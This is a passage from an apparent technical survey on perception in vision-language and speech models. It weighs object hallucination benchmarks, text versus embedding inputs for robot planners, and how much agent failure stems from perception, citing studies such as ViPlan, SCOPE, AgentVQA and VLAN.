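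POPE's accuracy figure counts phantom objects and missed objects together. A model with 80 percent accuracy might accept 40 percent of the absent objects and miss none of the present ones, or do the reverse. The questions also name the objects, so POPE doesn't measure how often a model would mention a phantom fork without prompting.

Phantom objects remain common in small open models. With the correction from *One Token, Two Fates*, LLaVA-1.5 reached 81.54 percent on POPE's hardest set of pictures and InstructBLIP reached 78.11 percent. Yang and colleagues found in their comparison of encoders that newer small models also make mistakes on such questions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) reports CHAIRₛ rates of 12.8 to 19.4 percent for three models after its own correction, compared with 15.2 to 20.3 percent for an earlier method.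 Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the descriptions often differ in length.

### Comparing the two views

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of pictures. Tong and colleagues built MMVP from pairs of pictures with similar CLIP vectors, so it contains far more encoder failures than an ordinary set of photographs would. Veikherman and colleagues used everyday photographs and asked about properties that captions often mention, which CLIP is likely to record because it was trained on captions. They also removed pictures that contained two objects of the same kind with different attributes, such as a blue mug beside a white one, where a model is most likely to attach a color to the wrong object. Both results can be right for their own pictures, but neither shows what share of failures in a robot's kitchen would come from the encoder.

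Probes can also overstate what a model could use. A probe learns from thousands of labeled examples of one question, while the language model has to answer any question with the same weights. The probe may also rely on a cue unrelated to the object, such as a kitchen background that makes "metal" likely. Chandhok and colleagues check for memorization by training probes on shuffled labels. If those probes still did well, they would be memorizing examples rather than reading facts. This check doesn't detect reliance on the kitchen background, because shuffling also breaks the link between background and label. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding that probes can exaggerate how much a model relies on a picture unless researchers repeat the test with the image removed.

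Probes can also understate what an encoder recorded. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained probes on 14 frozen encoders, including those of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. According to the paper, when a probe on averaged features scores near the shuffled-label level, the information may still be present. The same weakness made LLaVA's encoder look worse at spatial relations than LLaVA's answers.

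The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of question. Veikherman and colleagues limit their conclusions to color, material and shape, and shape was the hardest for their probe. A small patch can show that a table is red, but not that it is round. Counting and spatial relations would need a different probe, since finding a cat and a dog doesn't establish which is on the left. So the finding that most errors involve unused evidence is well supported for simple attributes in one older open model, less so for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and largely untested for position and direction, which a robot needs to pick something up.

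Researchers can examine only the answers of closed models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that appear different in size because of the circles around them, and on versions altered so that the textbook answer was wrong. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" GPT-5 scored 91.72 percent on the originals and 4.45 percent on the altered versions. With the misleading surroundings removed, it scored 96.55 percent on the originals and 52.24 percent on the altered versions.

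The drop was about twice as large with the illusion as without it, and the researchers attribute this to memorized answers. Smaller Qwen2.5-VL models showed the reverse pattern, which the researchers attribute to limits in visual processing. But GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered pictures that contained no illusion. Memory of famous illusions doesn't easily explain those failures, so GPT-5 probably has limits in visual processing as well as memorized answers.

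### An experiment that would decide

To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the encoder and the language model independently on the same pictures. The pictures should come in pairs that differ in one fact a planner needs, such as which side a mug's handle is on or which of two mugs is blue, and the researcher should select them without using an encoder.

Let A(E, L) be the accuracy of encoder E with language model L. The researcher first freezes E and trains the connector and the language model on many such pairs until accuracy on new pictures stops rising, which gives L′. The next step replaces E with an encoder E′ that preserves finer detail and repeats the training, which gives L″. Two differences then matter:

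gain from better use = A(E, L′) − A(E, L)

gain from a better encoder = A(E′, L″) − A(E, L′)

A large first difference would mean that the fact was in the original vectors and the language model hadn't used it, since no training can extract a fact from vectors that lack it. A large second difference would suggest that E had lost the fact. As a control, the researcher would repeat the training and testing on copies with the decisive detail erased. Any accuracy above chance on these copies would have to come from other cues.

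The second difference should be interpreted more cautiously than the first, because training can fail for unrelated reasons, as it probably did for one of Yang and colleagues' SigLIP 2 models. Repeating the experiment with several language models would reduce that risk. None of the studies described here combines all these steps.

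## Whether planners should receive text or embeddings

If a language model leaves much of the content of its visual tokens unused, engineers can train it to use them better, or they can give the planner only the text output of detectors and speech recognizers. In measurements so far, the better choice has depended on the task.

### The two positions

Supporters of written observations argue for separating perception from planning. In a vision-language model, the same weights interpret the picture and reason about it, so Xu and Sankar point out that both abilities get worse when engineers shrink the model to fit on a robot. A planner that reads text needs no capacity for vision, and an engineer can replace the detector without retraining the planner. People can also read what the planner received. Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, call this an "interpretable window"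 into the system, even for non-experts. If the kitchen robot leaves the glass on the table, its log might contain "vase, 1.2 meters, left", and the owner can see that the robot mistook the glass for a vase.

Supporters of embeddings reply that writing discards information, such as the crack in a glass when the object list has no field for damage. The designer could add that field, but the owner's next request may depend on something else. The data processing inequality applies to this step as it does to an encoder. If W is the program that writes the observation from the encoder's vectors E(s), then

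I(s; W(E(s))) ≤ I(s; E(s))

where I(a; b), the mutual information, measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a.

The inequality is a limited argument because it compares the text only with the vectors behind it. A detector with its own encoder or a second camera can supply facts that CLIP's vectors lack. The inequality also doesn't account for how much of the input's information the planner uses. A planner can make better choices from a short text it uses fully than from vectors that contain more information but go mostly unused.

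### How the text route began

Language models such as GPT-3 accepted only text in April 2022, when Zeng and colleagues at Google published a way to connect existing models through sentences without further training. To caption a photograph, a CLIP-style model scored lists of places, objects and numbers of people against the image. The software put the highest-scoring entries into a prompt, and GPT-3 wrote several captions from it. The CLIP-style model then picked the caption that best fit the photograph.

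A similar chain controlled a simulated robot arm. An open-vocabulary detector listed the blocks and bowls on a table. A language model turned the list and a person's request into steps such as "Pick the red block and place it on the blue block." A separately trained network converted each step into movements.

This design can lose visual detail. On 100 photographs, the system's captions scored 44.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, and 76.3 when the prompt included three example captions. ClipCap, which joins CLIP to the language model GPT-2 and trains the combination, scored 152.4. Part of the gap comes from that training, since ClipCap had learned the style of the captions used for scoring. But Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their system often left out the color of a shirt, a facial expression or how objects were arranged.

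A list written once goes out of date as soon as the robot moves something. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) therefore added text to the planner's prompt throughout the task, stating whether the last action had succeeded, which objects were present and which parts of the task were complete. The planner could also ask questions about the scene, which a person answered in the experiments.

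They tested the idea on eight simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, running each task 50 times with random errors in the camera picture and the arm's placements. Given only object names, the language model InstructGPT completed an average of 38 percent of runs. Adding reports of success or failure raised the average to 43 percent, and adding a description of progress instead raised it to 51 percent.

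The comparison also included CLIPort, a network that acts directly from the picture and the instruction. On the four tasks CLIPort had trained on, it averaged 58 percent success when given a software signal to stop, compared with 52 percent for the best text version. On the four new tasks, it completed none, while the text version averaged 50 percent. Scripts supplied the text feedback in these simulations, so the feedback contained no detector errors.

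### A text-only model and real detectors

Xu and Sankar's September 2026 study includes those mistakes. Their software estimates each detected object's distance in four ways: from where the object meets the ground, from the difference between two cameras' views, from the typical height of its class, and from a depth-estimation network. It uses the median of the four estimates and computes the object's direction from its position in the image.

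A program called a semantic serializer, which contains no learned model, then writes the text. It does as much of the arithmetic as possible in advance, converting distances into the bands "under 5 m", "5 to 15 m" and "over 15 m", and directions into left, center or right. It marks objects near a boundary between bands. When it selects an object, such as the nearest one, it also names the runner-up, because a fixed rule that relied only on the first choice got just 61 percent of questions right. An ordinary Qwen2.5 language model reads the text and picks one of three answers.

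The competing system was Qwen2.5-VL, which received the camera image. The test had 1,328 questions about counts, directions, distances, which kind of object was nearest, and objects in the robot's path. The table gives the share of correct answers for language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Random guessing would score about 0.33, and the 7B text model scored 0.41 from the wording of the questions alone.

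| Input to the language model | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, no training on the task | 0.6913 | 0.7462 |
| Text from detectors, no training on the task | 0.7673 | 0.7892 |
| Picture, after training on 16,000 examples | 0.8441 | 0.8577 |
| Text from detectors, after training on 16,000 examples | 0.8396 | — |
| Text from true object states, no training on the task | 0.9247 | 0.9699 |

Without training, text scored higher than embeddings at both sizes, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7B difference runs from 0.7 to 6.9 points. The lead came from questions about distance and counting. At 7B, text was 18.9 points better on distance and 13.6 points better on counting, but 6.2 points worse on naming the nearest kind of object. In a newer model family, text was 6.0 points ahead at 4B, but its 2.3-point lead at 8B was too small to distinguish from chance.

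This first comparison was unequal because the researchers had trained the detectors on other recordings from the same robot and estimated distances with two cameras, while Qwen2.5-VL had no such training and only one picture. A control that kept the language model fixed is more informative. When Qwen2.5-VL read the text instead of the picture, it gained 3.8 points at 7B and 9.5 points at 3B. With each object's number, name and distance drawn onto the picture, the model scored 12.4 points lower than it did with those facts as text.

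Training both 3B models on the same 16,000 examples removed the difference. The picture model then led by 0.45 points, well within the margin of error. So the pictures contained enough information to answer these questions, and the untrained model's errors came largely from failing to use it. This agrees with the experiments that found unused evidence inside vision-language models.

How the text was worded mattered as much as whether text replaced pictures. A bare list of objects scored 14 points lower than the picture. With true object states, an early version of the serializer's text scored 0.955 on a separate set of development questions, while a prose caption with the same content scored 0.804. Replacing the distance bands with plain numbers removed 71 percent of the text's lead over pictures at 3B and 83 percent at 7B.

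The text system still led by 4.1 points at 3B and 7.4 points at 7B after Xu and Sankar reworded every question and answer. They ran this test because the serializer's bands were also the answer options, so the text model could have won by matching phrases. A simpler program that chose answers from the same object data scored 0.8245 on the original wording, more than the 7B language model, but fell to 0.3479 after the rewording.

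A harder test used 3,974 questions that the serializer's designers had not prepared for, including distance limits of 7 and 22 meters, comparisons between kinds of object, and counts within a given radius. At 3B, the text system's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 1.2 and was no longer statistically clear. At 7B, text still led pictures, 0.5860 to 0.5448, but both scores had dropped by about 20 points. With plain numbers instead of bands, the 3B text system fell 4.7 points behind pictures, while the 7B text system did slightly better than with bands. A larger planner can apparently do some of the arithmetic itself, which would make the serializer's preparation less important.

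The top score of 0.9699 also needs careful interpretation. It is 11.2 points above the trained 7B picture model, and Xu and Sankar conclude that perception limits both routes. But the serializer's bands use the same boundaries as the program that generated the answers, so when the serializer is given true states, the text almost spells out many answers. The planner would have much more to work out on a question the designers hadn't foreseen.

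Text also saves time only if the planner reads the same observation repeatedly. The detectors needed about 0.95 seconds per picture on a laptop, and the text model then answered in 0.15 to 0.24 seconds. The 7B vision-language model took 1.1 seconds in total, so text saved no time on a single question. For ten questions about one picture, the text system took 2.8 to 3.3 seconds, while a vision-language model that stored the processed picture between questions took 3.7.

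All of these were multiple-choice questions about a campus, and the robot didn't act on the answers. Xu and Sankar mention recent work on continuous control that favors embeddings. Decisions in continuous control depend on the geometry of contact, and they know of no suitable vocabulary for describing it. For example, "glass, left, under 5 m" is far too coarse to guide a robot's grip on a glass.

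### ViPlan: checking facts or choosing actions

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, tested the choice on tasks with actions. In one design, a vision-language model only checks facts. The software turns a fact such as "holding bowl" into the question "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model answers yes or no from the picture. A symbolic planner, which is a conventional program, then uses the list of true and false facts to search for a sequence of actions. Before each action the model checks that the action is possible, and afterward it checks the result. If an answer doesn't match the plan, the software asks about all the facts again and makes a new plan.

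In the other design, the vision-language model receives the picture, the goal and the available actions, and chooses what to do. It chooses again after every action, so this design can also recover from a failed step.

The benchmark has 75 tasks in Blocksworld, where the agent stacks colored blocks in a given order, and 75 in a simulated household. The researchers screened 21 open models and fully tested the best five, which had 27 to 78 billion parameters and came from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. The table gives average success rates from the paper's latest version.

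| Role of the vision-language model | Blocksworld | Household | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts for a symbolic planner | 46% | 5% | 25% |
| Chooses actions itself | 9% | 34% | 22% |

In Blocksworld, the whole scene is visible and a few simple facts describe it. The stronger models were almost always right about which block was on or beside another. In the household tasks, even the strongest model was right less than 90 percent of the time about some kinds of facts, such as whether a cupboard was open or an object was within reach. An episode could require up to 120 such answers, and one wrong answer could make the symbolic planner's state useless. The planner could reach a dead end if the model wrongly answered that an action was impossible, while a wrong answer that an action was possible led the agent to keep trying it even though the simulator rejected it.

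A model that chooses actions itself can manage with less exact perception. Merler and colleagues showed this by giving InternVL3.5 38B blank images. Its success rate fell from 16 to 4 percent in Blocksworld but stayed at 24 percent in the household tasks, which it could complete from the written goal, the list of actions and its general knowledge of households. The household result is therefore weak evidence that embeddings deliver better perception, since at least this model did equally well with blank images.

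The Blocksworld result has a different weakness as evidence for written facts. The two designs differ in their planners as well as in the form of the observation. The symbolic planner is a search program, which is very good at ordering blocks, so some of the 37-point difference may come from better planning. An experiment to separate the two causes would have to give the symbolic planner's facts to the language model and let it choose the actions.

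In the household tests, both designs also received correct information about objects outside the camera's view, so a real robot would probably do worse with either. Merler and colleagues found the same reversal between domains in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so it isn't limited to open models. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently help, and in the household tests it lowered the success rate from 39 to 23 percent for models that wrote a full plan at each step.

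### Puzzles that exist as both text and pictures

Text describing a camera image depends on a detector that may be wrong. The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid this problem because a program can present each puzzle's colored grids either as pictures or as rows of numbers that omit nothing. The solver infers the rule that turns one grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid.

*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, November 2025) compared nine text and image formats. Structured text gave models precise coordinates for scattered grid cells, but it flattened the two-dimensional grid into a single line of tokens. Images preserved shapes, but the results depended on resolution because the encoder's patch edges may not line up with the cells. Giving the model both text and images raised the perception score by about 8 points and let the model check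 one against the other.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* also found that pictures were better for finding the overall pattern and checking an answer, while text was better for stating the rule and carrying it out. Using each form for the steps it suited improved results by up to 4.33 percent over text alone. The study reports that simply replacing the text with pictures made results worse, because the models applied rules imprecisely.

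Even complete text can be hard to use if the planner has to work out the relevant relations between objects itself. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a format that listed coordinates without these relations scored 3 out of 28 points on the opening screens of two games, although it used 3,500 tokens per screen. The model misidentified a gauge showing the remaining moves as decoration. Xu and Sankar's bare object list, which also left out the relations, performed poorly too.

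*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* reports a related gap. On tasks such as reading tables and finding a route through a grid, vision-language models did worse with pictures than language models did with the same tasks in text. These tasks favor text more than a kitchen scene would, because text can describe a grid completely but not a table covered in dishes.

### Speech as a transcript or as vectors

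Speech allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can use the same language model with a transcript and with vectors from an audio encoder. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked whether audio language models built for speech behave differently from Whisper followed by a language model. In February 2026 he defined the possible benefit of the audio as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

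where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer. For "Bring the glass", the transcript contains almost everything the robot needs, so ΔI is close to zero. For "Oh, wonderful, you broke another one", the tone may decide whether the speaker is angry or joking. The hypothesis is that when ΔI is close to zero, a speech model and a cascade with the same language model give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

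Billa paired Whisper large-v3 with the language model inside each of three open speech models: Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of identical answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. With four equally common answers, pₑ is 0.25, so 95 percent identical answers give a κ of about 0.93.

Ultravox and its matched cascade reached that value when they sorted spoken news items into four topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of these cases the transcript was correct, so the language model had made the mistake. Their agreement was lower on other tasks, at 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the cascade used a different language model, its agreement with Ultravox on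 the commonsense questions was only 0.65. Qwen2-Audio was less like its cascade, with agreement ranging from 0.54 to 0.85.

Billa then looked for a transcript inside the speech models. As Veikherman and colleagues did with visual tokens, he passed the vectors at each layer through the language model's word-choosing step. Almost no words from the transcript appeared in the first half of either model's layers. In Ultravox's last layer, 34 percent of the resulting tokens were in the transcript, and in Qwen2-Audio the share peaked at 23 percent. Given the recovered text, a separate copy of Ultravox's language model could classify news topics almost exactly as Ultravox did. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, the agreement was only 0.14, probably because the recovered text often lacked small words such as "not".

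Another test removed the directions in the vectors that best predicted the words. Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 78.9 percent. Billa concludes that speech models depend on an internal form of text. The drop may overstate that dependence, because accuracy also fell to zero on the positive-or-negative task, where guessing would score about 50 percent. The edit probably stopped the model from producing usable answers, regardless of what it still represented about the sentence.

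Noise reversed some of the speech models' advantages. Billa added the sound of several people talking, as loud as the speaker (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels). On the positive-or-negative task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of a Whisper cascade to 5.6 points behind. A team that chose between them using clean recordings would pick the worse system for a noisy room. Every clip contained speech, so the test doesn't cover the text that Whisper invents when nobody is talking.

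### What tone and timing add

In Billa's tests, speech models mostly did no better than a cascade even when the answer depended on how someone spoke, which should favor them. On clips from the television series *Friends*, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B named the speaker's emotion correctly 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent for Gemini and between 30.2 and 43.6 percent for the three open speech models. Gemini was clearly better at recognizing sarcasm, scoring 68.1 percent compared with 60.0 for the cascade.

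The open models' vectors still contained information about pitch and loudness in the last layer. Removing this information lowered Ultravox's emotion score by only 3.1 points, so the model had hardly used it. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18 points, but removing random directions lowered that score by 24, so Billa advises caution about the emotion results. He suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones, so that a model can't succeed by using the words alone.

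Timing is a separate advantage, which Billa's accuracy tests didn't measure. A transcript usually leaves out pauses, and in a simple cascade the planner waits until the recognizer has finished. MiniCPM-o 4.5 takes in new sound every second, so it could in principle react while the owner is still speaking, which matters if she starts to say "no, stop" as a robot moves toward a hot pan.

For ordinary requests, the two routes gave close results in more recent models. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, in which a model selects a software function and fills in its arguments, such as a name or a date. They converted 313 written requests to synthetic speech in six voices. In May 2026 they reported scores for three models given the original text, the speech or a transcript from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe.

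| Model | Original text | Speech | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Gemini scored higher with the transcript and the other two models scored higher with direct speech, but the differences were at most 1.5 points, or about five of the 313 requests. The better route for each model could easily change with another set of requests. The choice of model affected scores much more than the choice of route. So did making the requests ambiguous, which lowered Qwen3-Omni's score on written text from 62.2 to 37.6.

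When a model succeeded with text but failed with speech, the most common error was a wrong argument value, which accounted for 57 percent of such failures in Gemini and 40 percent in Qwen3-Omni. Wrong decisions about whether to act accounted for another 26 to 37 percent across the three models, so better word recognition might not close the whole gap between speech and text.

A cascade also lets the developer choose a stronger language model. On the original text, Qwen3-32B scored 70.7, about 8 points more than Qwen3-Omni. Transcription lowered the scores of the three models in the table by 1.7 to 5.2 points, so a cascade with Qwen3-32B would probably beat Qwen3-Omni's direct route, although Laskar and colleagues didn't report that combination. Their synthetic speakers don't hesitate or correct themselves as real callers do, and the requests don't depend on tone, so the results apply to tasks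 where a transcript should be enough.

### Conditions that favor each route

Written observations are the better choice when designers know in advance which facts the planner will need and can detect them reliably. They suit small planners, agents that make many decisions from one observation, and settings where someone has to examine mistakes afterward. The text should state relations and quantities in the terms the decision uses. For spoken commands, a cascade from speech recognizer to planner is a sensible default, especially in a noisy room if the recognizer handles noise well.

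Direct input is more attractive when the decision depends on something hard to name in advance, such as the shape of a handle, a stain or a tone of voice. It is also more attractive when the developer has enough training examples, as the tie in Xu and Sankar's study shows. The planner can still fail to use the detail, so the developer has to test whether it uses the specific fact that matters.

Giving the planner both text and embeddings is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence for it comes mainly from grid puzzles, where the text is always correct. In a kitchen, the text might list a vase when the image shows a glass. The planner would then have conflicting inputs, and fluent but wrong text could override good visual evidence.

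No published study compares text and embeddings as planner inputs for frontier models with everything else held equal. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Preview and Opus 4.5 to solve puzzles through text, images and code, but testing the effect of removing one form at a time was too expensive. *ViPlan* included GPT-5.2 but changed both the planner and the observation, and Laskar and colleagues covered single tool calls from clean requests.

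The missing experiment would have one frontier model choose actions for the same tasks with four different inputs: the camera image, detectors' text description of that image, both together, and a text description of the true state. Half the tasks would depend on facts that the designers of the text descriptions hadn't foreseen. Researchers could run it on closed models, because it requires access only to their inputs and actions. It would show whether the advantage of text disappears in large models, as the narrower lead at 8B suggests, or returns when an agent has to act over many steps.

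## How much agent failure comes from perception

A robot that comes back without the glass may have overlooked it, or seen it and planned badly, or both. Perception caused the failure if the same planner would have succeeded from the true state. Write A(ŝ) for an agent's success rate with its own perceived states and A(s) for its success rate with true ones. The share of failures that correct perception would remove is then

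(A(s) − A(ŝ)) / (1 − A(ŝ))

Only an oracle test, which reruns the agent with the true state, measures A(s). Many researchers use methods that require fewer resources. Some score perception and action separately on the same runs and compare the results. Others have a person or a language model read each failed run and name a cause.

All of these methods have trouble with failures that have more than one cause. Suppose the robot fails ten times. An oracle test of perception recovers four of the failures, a test that improves only the planner recovers three others, and the last three need both fixes. The two shares then add up to only 70 percent, and someone who has to name one cause per failure could blame perception for anything from four to seven.

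### Rerunning the agent with true information

In Xu and Sankar's study, giving the models the true object states removed 68 percent of the 3B text model's errors and 86 percent of the 7B model's, by the formula above, although the text nearly stated many of the answers. In *VSP* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on planning. They gave 13 vision-language models pictures of mazes with holes to avoid, or of stacked blocks to rearrange, and asked for a sequence of moves. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the highest overall score, solved 93 percent of the 3-by-3 mazes but 27 percent of the 8-by-8 ones.

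The researchers then replaced the pictures with complete descriptions in text or tables. Scores rose on every task, which suggests that many of the models' planning failures came from trouble reading the pictures. Gemini still did poorly on the tasks that required reasoning, so perception wasn't the only problem.

This kind of test changes the form of the input as well as its accuracy. A language model may plan better from a table than from a picture it has read equally well, and rewording a true description changed Xu and Sankar's scores by as much as 15 points. To control for this, each model could describe the picture in the same format as the true text and then plan from its own description. The difference between its results with the true text and with its own text would measure the effect of perception errors, and the difference between its results with its own text and with the picture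 would measure the effect of format.

Wu and colleagues also tested perception with separate questions, and the results depended heavily on the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right description of a maze from several options 96 percent of the time, but it was right only 66 percent of the time when asked whether a particular square contained a hole, where guessing would give 50 percent. The wrong descriptions may have been easy to rule out, or the model may have had trouble locating a square by its row and column. Either way, there is no single perception score to compare with its planning score.

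A model can fail such a question and still use the fact in its plans. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples per task, the older open model LLaVA-1.6 7B solved 60 percent of the mazes, up from 5 percent, and correctly judged whether a path was safe 93 percent of the time. But it scored 53 percent, barely above chance, on the question about a single square. It could hardly have planned around the holes without some information about where they were.

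### Naming one cause for each failure

*SCOPE* tests an agent that controls a pan-tilt-zoom camera. A language model plans, and it calls a separate vision-language model when it needs to count cars or read a sign. The researchers built 536 tasks in four simulated urban scenes and ran them with 19 pairings of planner and vision model. The planners were Qwen3 models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and the vision models had 2 to 9 billion.

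Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, read the record of each run, judged whether it had succeeded, and assigned every failure one of eight causes. Two of the eight concern perception: a wrong reading of the picture and a wrong count. The researchers then counted all failures with those two labels as successes, which raised average accuracy from 66.2 to 82.0 percent. The share of failures is

failures: 100 − 66.2 = 33.8 points

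failures labeled as perception: 82.0 − 66.2 = 15.8 points

share: 15.8 / 33.8 ≈ 46.7 percent

The researchers call this an oracle setting, but they never gave the planner the correct counts or readings. They got the 82.0 percent figure by rescoring every failure blamed on perception as a success. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, because a planner can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct count. The figure could also be too low, because failures that involved both perception and planning may have been labeled as planning failures.

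The boundary between the labels is also unclear, because the planner writes the questions that the vision model answers. If a question specifies only "car" when the task requires "car to the right", the vision model may correctly describe the wrong car. A planner can also recover from a poor reading by zooming in and sending another question, and the researchers note that even the strong planners sometimes failed to do this. Such a failure comes from the planner as much as from the vision model. The researchers checked the judge's decisions while building the benchmark and found strong agreement with their own, but they didn't run a formal study with outside raters.

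Perception's share of failures grows as the planner improves, even if perception stays the same, so a high share can reflect a good planner rather than a poor encoder. In the average above, 15.8 of every 100 runs failed because of perception and 18.0 for other reasons. If a better planner halved the other failures to 9.0, perception would account for 15.8 of 24.8 failures, or 64 percent. *SCOPE* reports this pattern among its strongest planners. It also appears in Xu and Sankar's oracle results, where the 3B and 7B models received text from the same detectors.

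A new vision model may not help even when perception causes a high share of failures. Changing the planner while keeping the same vision model moved average accuracy by 5.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the vision model, whereas changing the vision model while keeping the same planner moved it by at most 6.9 points. With the 80-billion-parameter planner, replacing Moondream2 with the newer Moondream3 raised accuracy at reading text from 55.6 to 83.3 percent, but lowered accuracy at describing things from 48.3 to 34.8 percent and the average over all eight task types from 70.6 to 69.3 percent. All of these vision models are small, so a much stronger one might have made more difference.

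*AgentVQA* labels a frontier model's failures. Its benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from 23 existing datasets on web browsing, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. Of the 22 models tested in 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 58.5 percent correct. GPT-5.6-sol scored 55.0 percent with extended reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.0 percent.

The researchers analyzed the errors of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked it to explain its answers and drew up a list of error types. They then had Gemini sort the errors into these types and checked 100 of the labels by hand. The table gives the most common type in each domain.

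| Domain | Most common error type | Share of analyzed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Failing to locate the right element on the screen | 78% |
| Games | Misreading the state of the game | 71% |
| Robotics | Confusing spatial relations | 65% |
| Spatial planning | Failing to account for the viewpoint | 62% |
| First-person video | Misperceiving motion | 39% |

The paper concludes that failures arise mainly before high-level planning. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as perception. Working out how a room looks from the opposite corner requires seeing the room and then reasoning about it. Counting viewpoint errors as reasoning errors would reverse the conclusion for spatial planning. The error labels also rely on Gemini's explanations of its own mistakes, which may not describe how it reached its answers.

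The effect of extended reasoning is another reason for caution. GPT-5.6-sol scored 38.2 percent without it and 55.0 percent with it. On web browsing, its score rose from 16.0 to 47.0 percent. The pictures were the same, so many of the failures without extended reasoning can't have been due to information missing from the image. The model may have needed the extra steps to use what its encoder had recorded, which would fit the earlier evidence of unused detail. The same comparison isn't available for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

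Failures are easier to label in a robot made of separate modules, because an engineer can inspect each module's output. OK-Robot, a 2024 system that moved objects around in real homes, is an early example. Its developers traced failures to specific causes, including retrieving the wrong object from the robot's memory of the room, poor grasps and hardware trouble. But identifying the first module that failed doesn't show whether the next one would have succeeded.

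### Scoring perception and action on the same run

*VLAN* doesn't need to judge what caused each failure. For each of 1,931 test routes, it checks whether a model's written guidance named the right type of obstacle, such as a traffic cone, and whether the model's predicted movements would succeed. A route succeeded if it ended within 30 centimeters of the goal and stayed at least 30 centimeters from the obstacle. The action scores match the paper's results for a drone that flies at a fixed height.

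The table gives results, in percent, for five of the seven open models. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the success rate on routes where the model named the obstacle correctly and on routes where it didn't.

| Model | Named, succeeded | Named, failed | Not named, succeeded | Not named, failed | Success if named | Success if not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 4.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 58.7 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
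| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 12.8 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 68.3 | 61.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 54.2 |

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did not name the obstacle correctly but still acted successfully on 20.1 percent of routes, and it named the obstacle correctly but failed on 16.7 percent. It was slightly more likely to succeed when it got the name wrong. The other six models had success rates at most 7 percentage points higher when they named the obstacle correctly.

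The design of the task explains much of this. At the drone's height, the obstacle didn't matter on 71 percent of the routes. The movement prompt also gave the obstacle's position and which side to pass it on, so a model could steer correctly without recognizing anything in the picture. Llama's failures also had little to do with obstacles. In 91.5 percent of them, the drone stayed clear of the obstacle but didn't reach the goal, and the predicted paths averaged only 59 percent of the correct length.

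A large share of runs in which both scores were wrong can therefore be misleading. For InternVL3.5-8B, these runs make up 66 percent of all failures (23.6 out of 35.9), which is the most that naming errors could explain. A rough estimate of their effect compares the failure rates with and without a correct name:

(38.6% − 31.7%) × 61.2% ≈ 4.2% of all routes

That is about 12 percent of the failures, assuming the two groups of routes are equally difficult. If cluttered scenes made both naming and steering harder, even 12 percent would be too high.

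These results are evidence against treating a model's description as its perception. A description is another output of the language model, produced from a different prompt, and it can be wrong about a fact that the model uses when it acts. For example, a drone needs a cone's position and size to avoid it, but not its name. A model can also write "traffic cone" and misjudge where the cone is. The researchers call the four groups outcome categories rather than a full separation of causes.

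The naming score is also uncertain. Models matched the right obstacle category 61 to 75 percent of the time in the appendix, but no model exceeded 45.3 percent in the four-way analysis. The two results must come from different scoring rules or different sets of routes. Either difference would move runs from one group to another without any change in the models.

Joint scoring would be more informative if the description and the action came from the same prompt, the prompt didn't reveal the obstacle's position, and the obstacle always affected the correct route. Even then, it would show only that the two kinds of error occur together. The seven models are also small. On a sample of 200 routes, Gemini 3.6 completed 90.0 percent of the drone flights and Llama 20.5 percent, but the paper doesn't include Gemini in the four-way analysis.

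### Misses are more common than phantom objects

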